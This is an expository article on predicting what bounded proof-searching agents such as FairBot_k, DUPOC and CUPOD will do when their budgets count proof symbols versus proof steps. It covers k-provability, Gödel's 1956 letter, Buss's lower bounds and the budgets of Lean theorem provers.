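# Predicting what a proof-searching agent will do when its budget counts proof steps

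## Proof-searching agents and the two ways to measure a proof

A proof-searching agent is a program that chooses between two actions by searching for a proof of a particular mathematical sentence within a fixed budget. If it finds a proof, it takes one action. Otherwise it takes the other, its default action. Researchers study such programs in agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised decision-makers, and in open-source game theory, which deals with games between programs that can read each other's source code. The predictor is whoever must say in advance what the agent will do. An overseer may want a prediction before letting the agent run, and another agent may want one before choosing its own move. The budget may count either the written symbols of a proof or its steps, and whether a dependable method of prediction exists depends a good deal on which it counts.

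### FairBot and a program that always cooperates

The best-known agent of this kind, FairBot_k, plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates (C) or defects (D). Two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0, so defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) studied the game between programs that read each other's code, and defined FairBot_k. FairBot_k searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) wrote the same agent in Python under the name DUPOC(k), for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation".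 Their version runs a proof checker on every string of up to k characters, in alphabetical order.

FairBot_k is interesting mainly for its games against agents like itself (for large k it cooperates with its own copy), but a simpler opponent is enough to show the predictor's problem. CooperateBot ignores the other player's code and always returns C, so the sentence "CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot_k" is true for every k and has a short proof. Even so, Critch points out that FairBot_k returns C only when k is large enough for the shortest proof, and returns D when k is too small.

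Critch and colleagues illustrate this effect numerically with an agent that reverses FairBot_k, cooperating by default and defecting if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Against a program that always defects, the agent cooperates when its budget is 10 characters, because the proof doesn't fit. With a budget of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. They think a hardworking undergraduate could write out that proof by hand, so a billion characters should be ample in any reasonable proof language.

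Predicting FairBot_k therefore requires more than knowing how the opponent behaves. The predictor needs the exact sentence that the agent is trying to prove, the proof system in which it searches, the number k and the unit in which k counts. The hard part is then finding out whether a proof fits within the budget. If the shortest proof took 5,000 characters, the agent would cooperate with a budget of 5,000 and defect with a budget of 4,999.

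### What counts as a proof

In ordinary mathematics, a proof is a piece of writing that persuades experts, but a formal proof is stricter. In *The Lengths of Proofs*, Pudlák (1998) defines it as a sequence or tree of steps, each of which is an axiom or follows from previous steps by a rule. A computer can check such a proof quickly.

The most common rule is modus ponens, which derives B from A and A → B. For example, it derives "0 + 0 = 0" from "0 = 0" and "0 = 0 → 0 + 0 = 0". Proof systems often specify many axioms at once with an axiom schema, a template whose letters can be replaced by any formulas. The schema A → (B → A) yields the axiom 0 = 0 → (0 = S0 → 0 = 0), even though 0 = S0, which equates zero with one, is false.

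Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. It has a few axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, such as ∀x. x + 0 = x ("every number plus zero is itself"), and an induction schema, which lets one conclude that a formula holds of every number if it holds of 0 and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n. PA has no symbols for programs, but its formulas can represent any computable function, so one can translate a claim such as "CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot_k" into a sentence about numbers. The formal name of a number is its numeral. In traditional PA, the numeral of 5 is SSSSS0, five successor signs in front of a zero, and the numeral of n is S^n 0.

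How well the predictor can do also depends on the difference between decidability and recursive enumerability. A question is decidable if some algorithm halts on every input with the right answer. It is decidable whether a string of symbols is a correct PA proof, since a checker only has to go through the lines. A set is recursively enumerable if an algorithm can list its members, even if it can never confirm that something is not a member. The theorems of PA are recursively enumerable because a program can go through all strings, test each one, and print the last line of every correct proof. Someone waiting for a particular sentence will eventually see it if it is a theorem, but will wait forever if it is not. No program can tell for every sentence which is the case, because provability in PA is undecidable.

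A FairBot with no budget would be in the same position. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes this agent, which searches proofs of unbounded length, and then FairBot_k as its terminating version. If there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, the unbounded agent searches forever and never makes a move. A budget lets it stop and take its default action, provided the search within the budget ends.

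### Symbols and steps

Krajíček (1989), in *On the Number of Steps in Proofs*, treats a proof as a sequence of formulas and each formula as a string of symbols. We can therefore measure a proof by counting its symbols or by counting its formulas, which are its steps. In a given proof system, a sentence is k-symbol provable if it has a proof of at most k symbols, and k-step provable if it has a proof of at most k steps.

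Authors do not quite agree on what a step is. Buss (1989), in *The Undecidability of k-Provability*, counts the distinct lines of a proof. Santos and Kahle (2021), in *k-Provability in PA*, count applications of rules, so that an axiom by itself costs nothing, though they add that their results adapt to a count of lines. A short derivation from their paper, written out in full, shows the difference. It proves A → A, where A is any formula:

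1. (A → ((B → A) → A)) → ((A → (B → A)) → (A → A)), an axiom
2. A → ((B → A) → A), an axiom
3. (A → (B → A)) → (A → A), by modus ponens from lines 1 and 2
4. A → (B → A), an axiom
5. A → A, by modus ponens from lines 3 and 4

Lines 2 and 4 are instances of the schema A → (B → A). Line 1 is an instance of another standard schema, (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)). The proof has five lines by Buss's count and two steps by Santos and Kahle's.

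If proof length is unlimited, it does not matter whether it is counted in steps or symbols, since every theorem has a proof with some number of each. Santos (2023), in *On Notions of Provability*, treats k-step and k-symbol provability as two cases of one idea. In both cases, a sentence is provable exactly when it has a proof within the limit for some value of k. The two measures differ only under a fixed budget, where the difference is sharp.

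A budget of k symbols leaves a finite list of candidate proofs, but checking them all is hopeless in practice for any interesting k. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about 610 trillion strings of 10 characters or fewer, and the number grows roughly thirtyfold with each further character. *Undecidability, Chaos and Universality in Arithmetic Terms* (2026) describes a machine that, like the Python agent, generates every string of length at most k and checks whether any is a proof of the required sentence.

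Infinitely many proofs fit within a step budget, even a budget of one line. Every instance of A → (B → A) is an axiom, and so a one-line proof of itself, and B can be a formula of any size. A single sentence can also have infinitely many proofs within the budget, so a predictor who cares about only one sentence may still face an infinite list. In the five-line proof, let A be 0 = 0, so that the last line is 0 = 0 → 0 = 0. B occurs in the first four lines but not in the last, so it can be S^n 0 = S^n 0 for any n. Each n gives a different five-line proof of the same sentence, and raising n by one adds ten symbols to the proof. The large formulas are unnecessary here, and a predictor could ignore them. In general, though, it may not be obvious how large the formulas in a proof with few steps need to be.

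The infinite list is a problem for the agent as well as for its predictor. An agent that tried every five-line candidate in turn would find a proof if one existed, but otherwise it would search forever and never take its default action.

### Why Critch counts characters and logicians also count lines

Critch gives a practical reason for his choice of unit. If a proof has three lines and the first is too long for any physical computer to store, we learn very little about it from its line count. For example, the sentence S^n 0 + 0 = S^n 0 has a three-line proof for any particular n. The first line is the axiom ∀x. x + 0 = x, the second is the axiom that if x + 0 = x for all x, then S^n 0 + 0 = S^n 0, and the third is the sentence itself, which follows by modus ponens. When n is 10^100, the numeral S^n 0 alone has more successor signs than the observable universe has atoms.

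How bad this is depends on notation. Critch assumes a proof system with binary numerals, where 5 is 101 and 10^100 takes 333 digits. He also allows abbreviations, so a proof has to spell out a long number only once. Both can make a proof far shorter in characters without changing the argument, though an abbreviation adds a line to the proof for its definition. So a predictor who knows that the budget is a million characters also needs to know how the agent writes its numbers.

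Character counts suit anyone who cares about running a search on a machine. Pudlák calls size the most important measure of a proof's complexity and compares it to time in the theory of computation. Logicians who count lines want to measure the structure of the argument, meaning which principles it applies and in what order, regardless of how long its formulas are. The three-line proof above uses the same argument for every n, so its line count stays fixed while its size grows with the numeral. A budget of three lines is therefore enough to prove S^n 0 + 0 = S^n 0 for every n. With numerals in the traditional notation, a budget of a million symbols runs out before n reaches 500,000, because the sentence alone has more than 2n symbols.

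Krajíček and Pudlák note in *The Number of Proof Lines and the Size of Proofs* that the size of a proof is trivially an upper bound on its number of lines. An agent with a budget of k lines can therefore prove everything it could prove with k symbols, and usually a great deal more. Bounding the size of a proof given its number of lines is much harder, because function symbols such as S and + let a formula contain enormous terms. Krajíček and Pudlák regard the question of how large the smallest proof must be, given the number of lines, as a good test of how well logicians understand first-order proofs.

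Both units, steps and symbols, go back at least to Kurt Gödel. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) recounts that his one short paper on the lengths of proofs, from 1936, compares how many steps the same theorems need in one theory of arithmetic and in a stronger one. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel counted symbols instead. He took it as obvious that a machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols, and asked how fast the best such machine would be. Gottlob Frege had complained in 1893 that an author can easily make a proof look short on paper by skipping links in the chain of inference. That complaint doesn't apply to a formal proof, which must include every link, so counting its lines at least measures something definite.

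### The k-provability problem

A line budget raises the k-provability problem, which Buss states as determining, given a formula and a whole number k, whether the formula has a proof of k or fewer lines. Santos and Kahle study the same problem for PA with their own count of steps. A solution would be a single algorithm for the whole proof system that halts with the right answer for every formula and every k.

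An agent that searches its whole budget of k steps takes its non-default action exactly when its target sentence is k-step provable, so solving the k-provability problem for that sentence predicts what the agent will do. An algorithm that solved the problem for a proof system would predict every such agent that searches in that system.

The k-step provable sentences are recursively enumerable, because a program can list all correct proofs and keep those with at most k steps. A predictor who runs this program will eventually find the proof if there is one, and will then know that the agent takes its non-default action. Otherwise, the program runs forever and the predictor learns nothing. To predict the default action, the predictor needs a way to rule out infinitely many candidate proofs at once, and Buss proved that for some proof systems no algorithm can do this in every case.

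## What to establish about the agent before predicting it

Since the existence of a prediction method depends on the proof system, the predictor should pin down the agent before looking for a method. The predictor needs six facts, and it makes sense to collect them in this order:

1. The exact sentence that the agent tries to prove. Critch and colleagues describe an agent called CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". A predictor who noted this down as "if my opponent cooperates, my opponent cooperates" would expect CIMCIC to cooperate with everyone, because that sentence is trivially true.
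2. The theory, which settles whether the sentence has a proof at all. If it has none, the size of the budget doesn't matter.
3. The axioms and rules. Two systems can have the same theorems but proofs of different lengths.
4. The unit in which the budget counts.
5. The default action.
6. The stopping rule, meaning whatever makes the agent give up.

Knowing that an agent searches in PA is not enough to fix the axioms and rules, because logicians write PA in many ways. The version in Santos has eleven logical axioms and schemata, seven axioms for arithmetic, the induction schema and two rules. The rules are modus ponens and generalisation, which derives ∀x. A from A. Santos notes that generalisation is dispensable, so dropping it would not change the theorems. It could still change what an agent does, because any proof that used the rule would have to be replaced, perhaps by a longer one. Other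 changes do not affect which sentences are provable in k steps. For example, Santos replaces the schema for passing from "every x" to a particular case with two narrower schemata that together have exactly the same instances, so every proof in one version is a proof in the other, line for line.

The default action matters most when the budget is small. CUPOD(k), for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", is the agent from the previous section that reverses FairBot_k. Against a program that always cooperates, neither DUPOC(10) nor CUPOD(10) finds a proof in ten characters, so DUPOC(10) defects and CUPOD(10) cooperates. With a billion characters both cooperate, since DUPOC finds a proof of cooperation and there is no proof of defection for CUPOD to find.

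A predictor also needs to check whether the budget allows proofs of exactly the maximum length. Critch introduces FairBot_k as searching proofs of fewer than k characters, but elsewhere in the same paper allows k or fewer. If the shortest proof has exactly k characters, the two versions take opposite actions.

### One proof, several lengths

An example from *Investigations into Proof Structures* (2023) shows how much the unit matters. It derives a long sentence from a single axiom, using only modus ponens. The letters stand for any formulas, and each use of a line may fill them in differently:

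1. ((A → B) → C) → (B → C), the axiom
2. A → (B → A), from line 1 and another copy of line 1
3. A → (B → (C → A)), from lines 1 and 2
4. A → (B → (C → (D → (E → C)))), from line 3 and another copy of line 3
5. A → (B → (C → (D → (E → (F → D))))), from lines 2 and 4

We get line 2 by substituting into the axiom so that its left-hand side is a copy of the axiom. Modus ponens then gives the right-hand side, C → (B → C), which is line 2 with different letters.

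This version has five lines and four rule applications. If the proof has to be a tree, each derived line can be used only once. Line 5 needs lines 2 and 4, line 4 needs two copies of line 3, and each of those copies needs its own copy of line 2. The tree therefore has seven rule applications and, with eight copies of the axiom, fifteen lines. An agent with a budget of six would find the proof if derived lines can be reused and miss it if they can't, whether the budget counts lines or rule applications.

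The gap can be much larger. The same paper discusses a proof by the logician Carew Meredith that takes 31 applications of modus ponens with reuse and 491 without.

Reuse helps less in the systems of the previous section, where every line is a particular formula and a proof can reuse a line only if the same formula comes up again. If A to F are six different equations, the three copies of line 2 are three different formulas, and none of the fifteen lines repeats, so Buss's count of distinct lines would give fifteen for this proof. Santos records a proof as a nested expression such as MP(L2, MP(L2, L1)), where MP is modus ponens and L1 and L2 are axiom schemata. A derivation used twice appears twice in such an expression, so the count would be seven.

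The word "line" can mislead. *Proof Complexity of Linear Logics* (2026) defines the number of lines in a proof as the total number of formulas in it, although its proofs consist of sequents, each of which can contain several formulas.

Abbreviations can reduce the number of characters a proof needs, but not the number of lines. Take the three-line proof of S^n 0 + 0 = S^n 0, with n = 1,000. The numeral occurs four times, so the proof has 4,000 successor signs. In a system like Critch's, one can define N as short for S^n 0, prove N + 0 = N, and expand the abbreviation at the end. That takes five lines but only 3,000 successor signs. An agent that counts lines never needs abbreviations, because writing them out in full and deleting the lines that define and expand them leaves a proof with no more lines than before.

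### Three meanings of a step budget

Even when the unit is clear, "an agent with a budget of k steps" can mean three different things.

- An ideal rule takes the non-default action if the target sentence is k-step provable and the default action otherwise. It leaves open how anyone would find out which is the case.
- An open-ended search is a program that tries larger and larger candidate proofs, all with at most k steps, and halts only when it finds a correct one.
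- A capped search is a program that tries the same candidates but also has a limit on symbols or running time. It takes its default action when it reaches the limit.

Suppose the budget is three lines and the capped search stops at a million symbols. The table gives the result for three target sentences, assuming that numerals use the traditional notation and PA is consistent.

| Agent | S^5 0 + 0 = S^5 0 | S^n 0 + 0 = S^n 0, with n = 1,000,000 | 0 = S0 |
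|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal rule | non-default action | non-default action | default action |
| Open-ended search | non-default action | non-default action | runs forever |
| Capped search | non-default action | default action | default action |

If k-step provability is undecidable in the agent's proof system, no program can apply the ideal rule correctly to every sentence, because such a program would decide k-step provability. For any single sentence, a trivial program can print the correct answer, but an agent that meets many opponents has to deal with many sentences. An agent that no one can build may still be predictable, at least within a restricted class. Critch and colleagues call agents with unlimited time and memory physically impossible, but point out that Barasz and colleagues found a finite-time algorithm for the outcomes of games between certain agents of this kind.

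An agent with an open-ended proof search never takes its default action, because it keeps searching forever if it finds no proof. A predictor who expects it to defect by default will be wrong, since without a proof it never makes a move, and the payoff table of the Prisoner's Dilemma has no entry for that outcome.

An agent that caps its search always acts, and a predictor can in principle find out how by running a copy, though the run may take impractically long. However, the agent misses any k-step proof larger than the cap. Raising the cap lets it find more of these proofs, but if k-step provability is undecidable, no computable way of setting the cap removes every miss. If one could compute, from the sentence and k, a cap large enough to admit a k-step proof whenever one exists, then searching up to that cap would decide k-step provability, contradicting the assumption.

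### The published Python code

The code by Critch and colleagues runs a proof search limited only by the number of characters. It stops at the first string that a function called `proof_checker` accepts, or when the strings run out. Changing `proof_checker` to reject proofs with more than k lines would be enough to add a step budget.

The code specifies the sentence the agent tries to prove, the unit of its budget, its default action and its stopping rule. It doesn't specify the theory, axioms or inference rules, because `proof_checker` is the one function that Critch and colleagues leave unwritten. They list general assumptions about the proof system, such as compact numerals and abbreviations. These are enough to prove their theorems about large k, but not to find the exact k at which CUPOD's action changes against a program that always defects.

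The checklist omits search order because it doesn't affect the outcome when a program checks every string within its budget. Critch and colleagues remark that two copies of DUPOC(k) would cooperate within a fraction of a second if the right proof came first in the list. If the budget limited time instead, the order could decide the outcome.

The stopping rule in the code also fails at k = 0. Critch and colleagues define CUPOD(k) for every k from 0 upwards, but the loop that generates strings ends only when a position counter equals the length bound. That counter is never below 1, so a bound of 0 never stops the loop. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD(0) should find no proof and cooperate. As written, it would search longer and longer strings until it found a proof, and then defect.

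### What automated provers count

Working theorem provers also normally run capped searches, but their caps rarely count proof steps. Many use Lean, a proof assistant in which one builds a proof from commands called tactics. Each tactic either settles a goal or replaces it with new goals. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026), which sets out a training method for Lean provers, measures a proof's length by its number of tactics.

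A single tactic can carry out several proof steps. Aesop, for example, is a Lean tactic that runs its own proof search, and its introductory guide includes a theorem whose entire proof is the word `aesop`. According to the guide, the tactic finds this proof in four steps. The proof therefore has length one if the predictor counts tactics and four if the predictor counts the rules that Aesop applies.

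The number of steps in a proof also differs from the number of steps in the search for it. By default, Aesop allows 200 rule applications in total and 30 along any branch of the search. The branch limit restricts how deep a proof can be. The total limit also counts rule applications on branches that lead nowhere, so the tactic can reach it before finding even a four-step proof. Setting an Aesop limit to 0 removes it, so a user who sets every limit to 0, including Lean's own, may get an open-ended search.

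Test files in a collection of Lean code on Hugging Face contain one error message for when an exhaustive search fails and another for when a search reaches its maximum number of rule applications. The difference is useful for prediction because a bigger budget might help in the second case but not in the first.

Provers that use language models can measure their budgets in other units. A best-first search always extends the most promising partial proof. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) defines the budget K of such a search as the number of attempts times the tactics generated per expansion times the expansions per attempt. Ten attempts with eight tactics at each of 100 expansions give a K of 8,000, but no proof found this way can have more than 100 tactics. For models that write a whole proof at once, K is the number of proofs they generate.

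Other budgets count interactions. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gave each model 40 turns per problem and allowed several tool calls per turn. A problem counted as solved only if the model submitted a proof that Lean accepted. *Numina Fuse* (2026) set limits of 80 turns and 30 minutes. A model can submit an entire proof in one turn, so a cap on turns doesn't directly limit the proof's length.

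Budgets that count tactics have the same problem as line budgets in PA. Aniva, Oikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Nazrin*, point out that the tactic `use`, which supplies an example to show that something exists, accepts an expression of any length, so there are infinitely many possible single steps. They propose a set of "atomic" tactics that offers only finitely many actions at any point but can still prove every provable statement in Lean. If there are never more than 1,000 actions to choose from, a budget of k atomic steps allows at most 1,000^k sequences of k steps, and a predictor could in principle try them all. But k atomic steps may prove much less than k ordinary tactics. *Symbolic Search Is Not Exhausted* (2026) describes a prover that instead keeps its look-ahead finite with separate limits on depth, width, nodes, characters and total work.

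Running a copy of a capped search reliably predicts the original's result only if both stop at the same point. *Hammering with Vampire in Lean* (2026) gave each tactic ten seconds of wall-clock time and ran the whole benchmark twice. The number of theorems a tool proved differed by up to two between the runs. Lean also has a deterministic cap, which counts units of internal work called heartbeats, but the count depends on how the proof is organised. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), splitting one proof into smaller lemmas cut its count from 1,600,000 heartbeats to 250,000, still above Lean's default limit of 200,000.

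Language models usually add randomness as well. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato, 2026) models success within a budget of B interactions as a probability. A predictor who doesn't know the model's random choices can only estimate that probability. A failed search is also weaker evidence than it is for the Python agents, because a language model proposes only some of the possible tactics and may overlook a short proof.

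### How a wrong specification shows itself

The first failed search will reveal a mistake about the agent's default action, while a mistake about its stopping rule may lead to the agent doing nothing when it should have acted, or ending its search too early. Robert (2025), in *maxHeartbeats ignored in some cases?*, reported setting Lean's limit to a billion heartbeats at the top of a file, but a tactic still stopped with an error message that gave the limit as 200,000. Anyone who relied on the setting in the file would have overestimated the budget by a factor of 5,000.

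A mistake about the unit is harder to notice, because it matters only when k falls between the two counts. An example is the sentence A → A from the previous section, with 0 = S0 as A. Its shortest proof in Santos's system has five lines and two rule applications. If the agent counts lines and the predictor counts rule applications, the predictor is right when k is below 2 or at least 5. For k = 2, 3 or 4, the predictor expects the non-default action, but the agent takes the default.

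An overseer who can choose the agent's target sentence can test how the agent counts steps. The overseer gives it A → A, raises k from 1 to 5 one at a time, and notes when the agent's action changes. If the agent searches its whole budget, a change at k = 2 means that it counts rule applications, and a change at k = 5 means that it counts lines.

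## Predicting an agent whose budget counts symbols

When an agent's budget counts symbols and the agent searches all of it, the predictor can always find out what the agent will do by carrying out the same search beforehand:

1. List every string of at most k symbols.
2. Run the proof checker on each string to see whether it is a correct proof of the agent's target sentence.
3. If a string passes, predict the non-default action. If none does, predict the default action.

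This procedure halts for every sentence and every k. An alphabet of a symbols yields a^j strings of length j, so the list is finite, with a + a^2 + … + a^k entries. The checker also halts on each entry. *An Introduction to Proof Theory* (Buss, 1998) gives a typical system for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", with ten axiom schemata and one rule, modus ponens. The checker compares each line of a string with the ten schemata and then looks for two earlier lines from which it follows. A string of k symbols has at most k lines, so the checker makes only finitely many comparisons. PA needs more schemata, but still finitely many. The prediction is correct because the agent takes its non-default action exactly when the target sentence is k-symbol provable.

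The argument needs a finite alphabet, but proofs in PA can use any number of variables. Writing the variables as x, x′, x″ and so on takes only two symbols. Sixteen symbols are then enough for PA: 0, S, +, ·, =, two brackets, ¬, ∧, ∨, →, ∀, ∃, x, the prime, and a mark that separates lines.

### The cost of exhaustive search

With this alphabet and a budget of 50, there are 16^50, or about 1.6 × 10^60, strings of the maximum length, and the shorter strings add a fifteenth more. A machine that checked 10^18 strings a second would need about 5 × 10^34 years to check them all. With a budget of 20, it would need 15 days. Each extra symbol multiplies the work by 16, so a machine a million times faster could handle only about five more symbols in the same time.

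Fifty symbols is very little room for a proof. The first line of the five-line proof of A → A takes 49 symbols when A and B are both 0 = 0. The predictor can save some work by skipping ungrammatical strings, such as those with unbalanced brackets, but the number of grammatical strings also grows exponentially with length.

An agent that searches in this way, like the Python agents of Critch and colleagues, must do the same work before taking its default action. Real provers use heuristics and can find proofs far too long for any exhaustive predictor to reach. If no proof fits within the budget, the default action is still the right prediction for such a prover, but the prover may not find a proof that does fit.

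### Certificates for the two predictions

If an overseer doubts the prediction that the agent will find a proof, the predictor can settle the matter by handing over the proof. A 50-symbol proof has at most 50 lines, each line has at most 2,500 pairs of earlier lines to compare it with, and each comparison involves about 50 symbols, so even an inefficient check takes only a few million operations. If the prediction is that the agent will find nothing, the obvious evidence is a record of about 10^60 failed checks, and no known method can always condense such a record into something short.

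Complexity theory describes this asymmetry with the classes NP and co-NP. A computation takes polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length of the input. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in co-NP if every "no" has one. "Does this sentence have a proof of at most k symbols?" is in NP, because the proof is a certificate for "yes". Asking whether the sentence has no such proof is in co-NP, because the same proof is then a certificate for "no".

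This classification assumes that the input gives the budget in unary, as a row of k strokes. In binary, a budget of a billion takes only 30 digits, and each further digit doubles the length of the proofs that the budget allows. A certificate could be exponentially longer than the input, and reading it would take too long. Chen and Flum use unary for this reason in *On Slicewise Monotone Parameterized Problems and Optimal Proof Systems for TAUT*. They also exclude proof systems that accept every instance of a propositional tautology (a formula that is true for every assignment of true or false to its variables) as an axiom. In such a system, checking a single line could be a hard problem.

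Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved that deciding whether a sentence has a proof of at most k symbols is NP-complete, even for propositional logic. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) also classes proof search in formal systems such as set theory as NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP. A polynomial-time predictor that handled every sentence and every budget would therefore show that P = NP. If every sentence without a proof of at most k symbols had a short certificate of that fact, then NP would equal co-NP. Most complexity theorists doubt both equations, but nobody has disproved either.

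Some predictions of the default action are nevertheless easy to certify. Take the target sentence p → q in propositional logic. It is false when p is true and q is false. All the axioms of Buss's system are tautologies, and modus ponens derives only tautologies from tautologies, so p → q has no proof of any length. Those two truth values are all the certificate that the overseer needs. The hard case is a tautology whose shortest proof is slightly too long. The sentence is true and the system proves it, yet the agent takes its default action. A truth table can't reveal this, because it shows only that a proof exists and not how long it is. (With 200 variables, the table would also have 2^200 rows.)

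### Gödel's letter and Buss's lower bounds

In his letter to von Neumann of 20 March 1956, Gödel asked how much of this exhaustive search can be avoided. The letter came to light only around 1989. Urquhart, in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, writes that one can see Gödel's question as the first formulation of P versus NP.

In *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, Gödel (1956) defines φ(n) as the number of steps the best possible machine needs, in the worst case, to decide whether a first-order formula has a proof of n symbols. He states that φ(n) is at least c·n for some constant c. If φ(n) were no more than about c·n or c·n^2, he says, a machine could do all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. The mathematician would pick n so large that if the machine found nothing, thinking further about the problem would be pointless.

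A general prediction method that needed little computation would have the same consequence. Anyone with a conjecture could make it the target sentence of an imaginary agent with a huge budget and, without running the agent, use the method to predict what it would do.

Gödel thought it entirely possible that φ(n) grows this slowly. He knew of no way to prove a stronger lower bound than c·n. If trial and error takes N steps, φ(n) would have to be around log N or (log N)^2, which is 200 or 40,000 for the 50-symbol budget, where N is 2^200. He pointed out that other finite problems allow equally large reductions, such as a calculation in number theory where the law of quadratic reciprocity replaces a long search with a few short steps.

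The letter gives no proof of the lower bound. Buss supplied one in 1995, along with a proof of a related conjecture by Stephen Cook. He works with Turing machines that have several tapes, and a standard axiomatic version of first-order logic. Buss states the two results as follows:

- No deterministic machine can decide in time o(n) whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols.
- No nondeterministic machine can decide this in time o(n/log n).

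A machine runs in time o(n) if its number of steps eventually falls below every fixed fraction of n as n grows. A nondeterministic machine accepts if any of its possible guesses succeeds, so it resembles a predictor who always has the right proof. For some formulas, even this machine needs almost as many steps as the budget has symbols.

Buss's proof resembles Gödel's argument for incompleteness. Suppose a machine M could decide in δn steps, where δ is a small constant, whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols. Let F be a formula that amounts to "M does not accept F within δn steps". If F were false, M would accept it, so F would have a proof, which a false formula can't have. F is therefore true, and M doesn't accept it. But writing out M's run on F proves F. If this proof has at most n symbols, M's answer is wrong.

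The difficult part is keeping the record of M's run that short, because copying out the tapes after every step would take far too many symbols. Buss divides the tapes into blocks of about log n symbols and the run into stretches of about log n steps, and records the computation only at the boundaries between stretches.

For a budget of a billion symbols, these bounds imply that the predictor needs at least on the order of a billion steps, which is not much more than it takes to read one proof of that length. Exhaustive search would take 16^1,000,000,000 checks. The theorem does not determine where the true number of steps lies between these two figures.

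Buss argues informally against Gödel's optimism. He assumes that discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult, even for people and machines working together. He adds that one can phrase some of this difficulty as questions about n-symbol provability, where n is not excessively large. It follows that no feasible method answers such questions reliably.

### P versus NP in December 2026

P versus NP is still open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), Lance Fortnow writes that he believes P ≠ NP, sees no good approach to a proof, and does not expect one in his lifetime. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) puts his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% and leaves open whether a proof will come within days or take much longer.

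Two results from the autumn of 2026 come close to the predictor's problem. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the 1970s. The result concerns circuits that can only add and multiply. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that such circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computers, so the result doesn't rule out a fast predictor.

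The other result concerns 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions on up to three variables each. The Exponential Time Hypothesis states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^o(n) steps, so exhaustive search would be close to optimal. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis in October with an algorithm that also counts the solutions, and OpenAI refuted it independently.

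A predictor could translate "this sentence has a proof of at most k symbols" into a 3-SAT problem and run the new algorithm on it, but the translation may need many more than k variables. If it needed k^2, a running time of 2^o(k^2) could still be worse than trying all 16^k strings. In any case, OpenAI's algorithm, at least, would give no practical gain. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it still searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory.

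The AI proofs weaken Buss's premise that mathematics is inherently difficult for people and machines, since machines have now settled questions that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. But in each case a proof existed. Predicting a default action requires showing that no proof fits within the budget, and a prover that is good at finding proofs is not necessarily good at showing this.

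Even an answer to P versus NP might not tell us which problems we can solve in practice. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP with an algorithm too slow to use, and that solvers could work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP.

### Predicting with less computing power than the agent

A predictor with less computing power than the agent can't repeat the agent's whole search, but this is a small handicap if the agent really does check every string. Checking all strings of up to k − 3 symbols takes about 1/4,096 of the work of checking all strings of up to k. A predictor that stops there and predicts the default action if it has found no proof will be wrong only if the shortest proof has k − 2, k − 1 or k symbols. This method doesn't help against a prover that uses heuristics to find long proofs. No known general method takes little computation for the predictor, but there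 are shortcuts in particular cases.

The simplest way to predict cooperation is to have a proof already. Against CooperateBot, the predictor can write out a proof that the program always returns C, count its symbols, and predict that FairBot_k will cooperate if the count is at most k. The proof has to be in the agent's own proof system, since translating it could make it longer. If the proof has 5,000 symbols, the predictor knows that FairBot_k cooperates with any budget of 5,000 or more, but not whether it cooperates with a budget of 4,999, because there may be a shorter proof. For two copies of FairBot_k with large k, a bounded version of Löb's theorem guarantees that a short enough proof exists, so the predictor doesn't have to search for one.

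Another shortcut is available when the predictor knows that the target sentence is false. Critch and colleagues show that FairBot_k never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because a sound proof system has no proofs of false sentences. A predictor who can see that the opponent will defect therefore knows that FairBot_k will defect too, however large k is. By the same reasoning, CUPOD(k) always cooperates with a program that cooperates with it. The shortcut works only if the predictor can find out what the opponent will do without first predicting the agent.

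A sentence that is itself longer than k symbols also has no k-symbol proof.

A predictor who meets the same target sentence with different budgets can find the length of its shortest proof once, then compare it with each new budget k. Finding that length can take a very long search.

Chen and Flum (2010), in *On the complexity of Gödel's proof predicate*, asked whether a single prediction method could have a running time equal to a fixed power of the budget multiplied by a factor that depends only on the sentence. They proved that no such method exists if a stronger version of P ≠ NP, extended to larger time limits, is true.

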